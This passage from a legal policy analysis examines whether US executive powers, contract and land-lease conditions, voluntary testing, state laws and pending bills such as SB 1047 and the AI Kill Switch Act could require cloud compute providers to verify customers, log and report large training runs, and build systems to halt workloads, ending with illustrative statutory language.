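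The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has come closer to imposing capability duties. Its data security settlements have required individual companies to adopt specific security practices and submit to outside audits. But the FTC first needs evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice, and a provider that honestly rents chips to Alder has probably not committed one. The Institute thinks such settlements could be a stopgap for AI oversight but not a permanent substitute for licensing.

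The argument for legislation is therefore strong for shutdown systems and any duty covering American customers. It is weak for identity checks and record keeping on foreign customers, because IEEPA already supports these requirements and providers would have little to build.

### The Institute for Law & AI's verdict

The Institute for Law & AI reached a similar conclusion while Executive Order 14110 was still in force. Its short answer was that existing powers could not support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, as well as the creation and release of advanced models.

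The Institute argued that a licensing program for a transformative technology should not normally be created by "executive fiat without any congressional input". It also found that some existing powers would contribute only indirectly or partially and that others would probably face serious legal challenges. It still expected the government to rely on existing powers in the near term, because new legislation might be years away.

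The example duty would not require a license to train or release a model, and the Institute had a more ambitious system in mind. Its answer therefore does not rule out a narrower duty under existing law. But the government's position on domestic reporting has weakened since then. President Trump has revoked the order that required the reports, and section 705 of the DPA is about to expire.

### Emergencies and export laws that last

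Supporters of executive action can point to emergencies that have outlasted several presidents. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, President Clinton one over weapons of mass destruction in November 1994, and President George W. Bush one over terrorism in September 2001. Their successors renewed all three for decades. By the Institute's count, IEEPA was the sole or primary statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

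A large regulatory system with its own agency can evidently run on an emergency declaration renewed each year, as export control did for 17 years. When the previous export statute lapsed in August 2001, President Bush declared an emergency and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to keep its regulations in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued licenses and punished violations on that basis until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018.

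This history shows that emergency powers can be temporary in name only. But the export regulations already existed in 2001, companies were used to them, and both parties wanted to keep them. They also governed dealings with foreigners, which IEEPA covers. Because IEEPA requires a foreign interest, it would not cover the American version of Alder even if the emergency were renewed for forty years.

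ECRA is even more durable because it needs no renewal. But the AI Diffusion Rule shows that rules issued under a permanent statute can be temporary. ECRA also has the same gap for American customers.

### Conditions on contracts, grants and federal land

The government can also set terms when it buys a service, gives a grant or leases land. A company that wants the contract, grant or lease has to accept those terms, so the government does not need a statute that binds the whole industry.

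#### Purchasing

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act lets the President set policies for government purchasing. According to the Institute for Law & AI, courts generally accept contract conditions that have a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient purchasing. Standard clauses already require some suppliers to track and report ozone-depleting chemicals. The Institute thinks an order adding AI safety conditions to all AI-related federal contracts would probably survive a challenge.

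The government has strong legal authority to set contract conditions that cover its own workloads. It could require a provider to log every job it runs for the Pentagon and be able to halt any of them within an hour. But the provider could limit that system to the part of its business that serves the government. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate clouds for government customers, so Alder's training run might never use the machines that the contract covers.

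To cover Alder, the contract would have to regulate the provider's commercial business too. The Institute goes further and suggests the government could bar contractors from dealing with companies that do not follow the same safety conditions. It calls this "novel and aggressive" but thinks courts would probably uphold it.

That may be too optimistic. In 2021 President Biden relied on the same purchasing statute to require federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking the requirement. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, but vacated its decision after the government dropped the requirement. A shutdown system for every commercial customer would have even less to do with efficient government purchasing than keeping contractors' employees healthy does.

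Companies can also avoid purchasing conditions by giving up government work. The largest providers probably would not, but Alder could move to a smaller provider with no federal contracts. A federal contract also does not create an exception to the Stored Communications Act, so a provider that promised to report Alder's run would still need Alder's consent, which the provider could request in its standard terms.

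#### Grants

Presidents have less freedom to attach conditions to grants, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, but they still try. In December 2025, the White House ordered officials to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". A similar condition on AI research grants could influence universities, but most commercial cloud providers do not depend on grants.

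#### Federal land

Land leases offer a better way to reach private training runs. President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on January 14, 2025. It told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites that companies could lease for data centers capable of training the most advanced models.

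Applicants would have had to describe the training they planned to do there. The leases would then have required companies to:

- follow security standards that protected the site's equipment and the models' weights;
- sign an agreement with the Commerce Department to help evaluate the risks of models developed, run or stored there;
- report information about investors, and limit the involvement of anyone the Defense or Energy secretary considered a security risk.

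These terms covered private work as well as government work. If Alder had trained its model at one of the sites, the Commerce Department could have sought to evaluate the model even though Alder had no government contract. The terms would not have applied if Alder had used a data center on private land next door. The order also did not require anyone to log every large workload or build a shutdown system.

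President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on July 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). The new order still offers federal land and military sites for data centers and adds possible loans, grants and tax incentives, but it omits the earlier order's testing and investor-reporting terms.

The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), criticized the old order's diversity and climate requirements. The new administration may therefore have dropped model evaluations because they were in the same document as policies it disliked. A later president could restore the evaluations, since the power to lease federal land comes from older statutes.

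Signed leases are more durable than the order that led to them. If the government had leased a site for 20 years on the original terms, revoking the order would not by itself have changed the company's obligations. Officials could still have agreed to waive them. Land leases could therefore support a lasting duty at a few large sites, but not across the industry.

### Voluntary testing

The government has also tested AI models without ordering developers to cooperate. Ball and Frazier noted in May 2026 that leading developers already shared models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. They proposed a regular testing period two or three weeks before release. Developers would have good reason to agree, since none would want to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping testing. Cooperation might also persuade Congress that it need not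 require tests.

The best argument for waiting to legislate is that testing can begin immediately, no court has to read the DPA broadly, and officials can learn what they need to know before Congress writes detailed rules.

President Trump adopted a version of the idea on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, developers can give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on these models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

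The public has little basis for judging whether the arrangement works. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration finalized the framework on August 3 without disclosing the document, the tests or a start date. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

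The testing office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has also become less independent. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the office as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research.

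Developers can also stop cooperating. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Companies have some reason to hesitate. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to keep those commitments consistent with what they tell Congress and regulators.

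Even full cooperation would not replace the example duty, because the government tests models that developers bring to it. A provider's records could reveal a developer that had not come forward. If Alder told nobody about its training run, the testing office could not test the model and might not know it existed.

### When a statute freezes the wrong rule

A lasting duty is a problem if its details are wrong. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping. Personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

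Computing thresholds are especially likely to become outdated. At one dollar per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost Alder roughly $70 million with H100 chips but only $31 million with B200s, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller customers.

It could also miss important models, because developers keep getting more from each operation. Winter and Bullock point to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

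Winter and Bullock would have an agency define which models the law covers, because an agency can update a regulation much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. An express instruction from Congress to set and revise a threshold would also put BIS in a stronger position in court than a general power to "regulate" transactions, because *Loper Bright* requires judges to respect powers that Congress has delegated.

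Winter and Bullock acknowledge that delegation has drawbacks. Agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures, and giving them broad control over an important technology may raise constitutional problems. An earlier version of SB 1047 had no cost threshold, and legislators probably added one to assure start-ups that the law would cover only very large businesses. Congress could offer similar assurance by setting a range within which BIS could move the threshold and requiring an annual review.

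Delegation also brings back some of the risk of revocation. If Congress let BIS decide whether providers had to build anything, a new administration could remove the duty by changing a regulation. The FCC's 2025 reversal on network security left the duty to build wiretap capability intact, because Congress had put that duty in CALEA itself. A compute statute could likewise name the covered companies and the capabilities they must have, and leave BIS to set the computing threshold, the report format and the technical standards.

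## What bills in Congress and the states would authorize

One section of SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required companies that run large computing clusters to check their customers, keep records and be able to shut workloads down. The bill would have mainly regulated AI developers, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. No other American bill has come as close to requiring cloud compute providers to build oversight capabilities.

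### The computing-cluster section of SB 1047

*SB 1047* defined a computing cluster much as Executive Order 14110 did, as a set of machines on a fast network that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which generally meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The operator would have needed written policies and procedures to:

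- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and check again before each later use on that scale;
- retain the IP addresses the customer used and the time of each access;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
- "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

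Like CALEA, the last item requires companies to have a capability, in this case the ability to shut down a customer's work. An analysis for the California State Assembly described this as part of the bill's "know your customer" requirements. That description understates the requirement, because a company can check a customer's identity without being able to halt the customer's work.

The section covered both American and foreign customers, which neither IEEPA nor ECRA allows. In other respects it was weaker than the example duty. Operators did not have to find out who owned a customer, estimate how many operations the customer had run, or tell the state when a large training run began. The bill also named no official who could order an operator to use its shutdown system. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but that would usually take much longer than an hour.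 CALEA does not authorize wiretap orders either, but older statutes already did, whereas California had no comparable law for computing.

The cost threshold would have excluded some very large customers. Alder's 20,000 B200 chips would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough to meet the computing threshold. But at one dollar per chip-hour, the rental would cost $43.2 million, less than half the cost threshold. Alder's provider would have had no duties under this section unless the market price was above about $2.31 per chip-hour.

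The penalties were also small. An operator faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Alder pays $20,000 an hour in rent, so the maximum penalty for a first violation equals two and a half hours of rent.

Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to the cluster section, though he did not single it out, because the same thresholds triggered the operator's duties.

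### What California kept

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report serious incidents. It does not require cloud providers to identify customers, log their workloads or build a shutdown system.

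The only surviving provision on computing clusters is CalCompute, a plan for a public cluster that researchers could use. The plan depends on state funding, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. CalCompute would supply computing power, so it would not help the state oversee private clusters.

Other states also moved toward disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill and found that all three would make major developers publish safety and security protocols. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such documents. Legislators could agree on them partly because leading developers already wrote them voluntarily. A duty to build shutdown systems would have required new work from a different group of companies.

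### A federal bill for chip sellers and cloud providers

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to examine the safeguards on the most powerful models. Cloud providers and sellers of advanced AI chips would have had to meet know-your-customer standards and report to the office.

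Four of the sponsors had explained the idea in an outline that April. Under the outline, anyone who sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI development would have to report large purchases or usage and vet customers, especially foreign ones. Including chip sellers would have helped cover developers that train on their own machines, a gap in the example duty, because those developers still have a chip supplier.

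The bill did not require providers to build a shutdown system. It had no realistic chance of passing, because that Congress ended about two weeks after the senators introduced it.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that now dominate the debate in Congress. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The duties fall on developers. Published summaries list none for cloud providers, though a summary can easily leave out a minor provision.

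#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first version in July. It relied on independent verification organizations, private bodies that an Under Secretary of Commerce would license to check the largest developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) also lists transparency reports, incident reports and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the law.

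Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that the bill would let officials suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, which could include halting a training run in progress. If Alder ignored a suspension order, officials would have to turn to its cloud provider, but the bill's summary mentions no requirement that providers prepare for this.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

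#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his news release. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the verification.

Approval at that stage comes too late to help with the example duty, because Alder would have finished training its model before applying for permission to release it. If Alder never applied, the government would need another way to learn that the model existed.

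#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. Maloy, from Utah, is the only Republican backing any of the three current proposals. The bill includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

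The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing office limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models".

Computing power is one of the main inputs, so this provision could matter a great deal for cloud providers even if it does not mention them. If the office limited Alder to 10²⁶ operations a year, Alder could report that it had complied, and the evaluators could inspect its records. A cloud provider's log would let them check those records independently, which would be especially useful if Alder had rented extra chips under another company's name. Congress would have to require that log separately, and the Stored Communications Act (SCA) would restrict how officials could get it.

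Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Halt orders issued before then would depend on whatever shutdown methods companies already had.

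The drafts and introduced bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they pass first. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, so the texts are better evidence of what some members want than of what providers will have to do.

#### A shutdown duty for developers

The AI Kill Switch Act is less ambitious and comes closer to CALEA's approach. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to "maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

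Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that the bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Unlike SB 1047, it would both require companies to build capabilities and let the government use them. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records for investigators, including the model's weights.

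A developer's switch works well if the developer is willing to use it and still controls the model. It is much less useful if the developer refuses an order, or if thieves copy the weights and run them on rented chips elsewhere. In both cases the cloud provider may be the only company able to stop the work, though its switch can stop only what runs on its own machines. A government worried about both situations would want developers and providers each to have a switch.

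#### Plans and drafts that touch computing power

Another bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 2938 from 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to include proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware. Congress would decide later whether to require that monitoring.

The Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, contributes even less. Its section on frontier models became the July FRONTIER Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft also includes measures on data center energy efficiency, but those don't address who is using the chips.

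### The proposals against the example duty

The ratings below are based on what each text would require of cloud providers, and any similar duties on developers are noted. The ratings for the three newest federal proposals are based on summaries.

| Text | Identify | Record | Report | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, but not owners | Partly: access times, not operations | Only on request | Yes, "promptly" |
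| SB 53 (in force) | No | No | No; developers report incidents | No |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (expired) | Yes | Partly, through customer checks | Partly | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No | No | No; developers report incidents | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No; developers keep incident records | No; developers report incidents | No; developers must have a switch |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | No; developers report incidents in the July version | No; officials can block a model |
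| MONITOR Act | No | No | No; developers seek approval | No; officials can refuse release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No | No | No; developers report incidents | No; officials can halt a model |

SB 1047 is the only bill that would have required providers to build a shutdown system. Of two current bills that concern cloud providers, the Remote Access Security Act would regulate rentals by foreigners, and the Cloud Security Act would permit providers to report suspicious foreign customers. Neither would apply to American customers.

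Congress may have good reasons for starting with developers. Developers know what a model can do, while a cloud provider usually sees only how heavily its chips are used. Rules for developers also cover companies that train on their own machines. But regulators would depend on developers to report themselves, which is also the weakness of voluntary testing.

### Could a state do it instead?

State legislatures can generally regulate businesses to protect the public without a delegation of power from Congress, and their authority does not depend on an emergency, an export or a foreign customer. California could therefore pass the cluster section of SB 1047 again as a separate law, which could cover American customers from the start.

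Reporting would be the hardest requirement for a state to impose, because the SCA's ban on giving customer records to a "governmental entity" covers state as well as federal agencies, and a state cannot create an exception to a federal statute. California could order a provider to log Alder's workloads but could not simply order it to send the state that log. SB 1047's requirement to give records to the attorney general on request would probably have conflicted with the SCA whenever the records identified a customer. A state can more safely require providers to identify customers, keep records and build shutdown systems, then use a subpoena or court order when it needs the information.

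Geography also limits what states can regulate. If Alder is in Texas and its chips are in Virginia, California has little claim to regulate the rental. The Supreme Court gave states considerable freedom to regulate in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. But that law governed pork sold in California. A rule about computing that neither takes place in the state nor serves anyone there would be harder to defend. Virginia could regulate more machines than California because it has so many data centers, but it would also lose more if providers built elsewhere.

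A state would be wise not to single out foreign customers. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, because it interfered with sanctions Congress had entrusted to the President. A state rule aimed at Chinese AI developers could similarly conflict with federal export controls. SB 1047 avoided most of that risk by treating all customers alike.

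#### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws since 2025, with little success in Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but the annual defense bill passed the next month without such a provision.

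President Trump then acted without Congress. In the December 2025 order that threatened states' broadband money, he also told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law. Against a cluster law, its best arguments would be that the law conflicts with the SCA and burdens interstate commerce. It could not cite a federal statute on domestic AI computing, because Congress has not passed one.

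The order also called for a federal bill that would override state AI laws but leave alone state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. That exception probably has more to do with where companies build data centers and how they get electricity than with cluster laws, but a state could still quote it to defend one.

Congress has become less inclined to override state laws during 2026. The Great American AI Act would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful overall because it overrode state laws so broadly. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he urged Congress to fix the draft instead of abandoning it.

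The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to Policy Gradients, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. A state law requiring cloud providers to check customers or build shutdown systems does not obviously fall into any of those categories. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift.

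States can therefore do more than the administration's opposition suggests. But nationwide providers might face incompatible shutdown standards, and no state could supply the reporting that makes the other duties most useful. A state law would work best as a trial of customer checks and shutdown systems. Congress could then use the results to write a national statute.

### What a compute statute would have to say

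A federal statute based on CALEA would have to settle six matters that the current proposals leave open for cloud providers.

The statute should state what a provider's systems must be able to do, as CALEA does for wiretaps. A power to order providers to "halt dangerous models" is not enough, because a provider could have no quick way to obey a valid order. Congress would also need to say who can give that order and on what grounds.

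A statute with SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second could exclude Alder's provider, whose 20,000 B200s can theoretically perform only 4.5 × 10¹⁹. A threshold of 10¹⁹, equivalent to 10,000 H100s or about 4,400 B200s, would include it. The statute should count a company's machines across all its American sites together, so that the company could not avoid coverage by splitting them among sites. It should also cover developers that use their own machines, whom the example duty leaves out.

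**Rulemaking.** An agency would need power to set report formats and technical standards, including how many workloads a provider must be able to halt at once. It should also be able to adjust the reporting threshold within a fixed range. A range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations would mean training costs of about $3 million to $310 million, at one dollar an hour for a B200. BIS is the natural choice because it already knows the chip industry, although the three current proposals would give AI oversight to a new regulator in the same department.

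**Penalties.** The July FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million a day is about twice what Alder pays its provider daily, so it would give the provider a financial reason to obey an order to stop Alder's run. CALEA's maximum of $10,000 a day would be too small to do that. A provider with a larger customer could still profit by disobeying, so Congress might set the maximum at $1 million or twice the day's revenue from the workload, whichever is greater.

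The statute would need an exception to the Stored Communications Act for the required reports, limited to facts such as the customer's identity, dates, location and number of computing operations. Officials should still need a warrant to obtain the customer's code, training data or finished model.

Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose. That is reasonable for most AI rules, but there is a good case for uniform technical standards for shutdown systems, because a provider may run one control system across many states. Congress could adopt those standards and still let states regulate developers or require more from providers in other ways.

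A short version might read as follows. The wording is an illustration and comes from no bill.

The proposed section would cover any person whose computing equipment in the United States can together perform at least 10¹⁹ operations per second, whether that person rents the equipment to others or uses it. Covered operators' systems would have to be able to verify the identity of each large customer, record each large workload, report each large training run to the Secretary, and halt a specified workload within one hour of receiving an order. The Secretary would define large customers and workloads by rule, set technical standards, and set the threshold for a large training run between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. The Secretary could order a halt only to prevent an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and would have to offer the affected customer a hearing within three days. For each day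 of a violation, an operator would be liable for up to $1,000,000 or twice its revenue that day from the workload concerned, whichever is greater. Sections 2702 and 2703 of title 18 would not bar the required reports to the Secretary. States could not set different technical standards for the required capabilities, but could otherwise regulate operators and developers.

This language would remove most of the doubts about authority under existing statutes, but Congress would have to make difficult choices, including how imminent a threat must be. Subsection (d) excludes threats that are serious but not imminent, such as a model that might help someone build a weapon a year later. A broader test would let officials act earlier, but it would give them more power over lawful businesses and make a constitutional challenge more likely.

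The definition in subsection (b) also has a drawback. As chips improve, smaller and smaller companies will meet its threshold of 10¹⁹ operations per second, so Congress might let the Secretary raise it. If the Secretary could raise it without limit, a later administration could exempt every provider without repealing the statute. Capping the threshold at 10²⁰ would prevent that while leaving some room for adjustment.

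The requirements should take effect at different times. Providers could start identifying customers and keeping basic records within months, while Congress could allow 18 months for the shutdown system, the same period the FCC allowed for broadband wiretaps.
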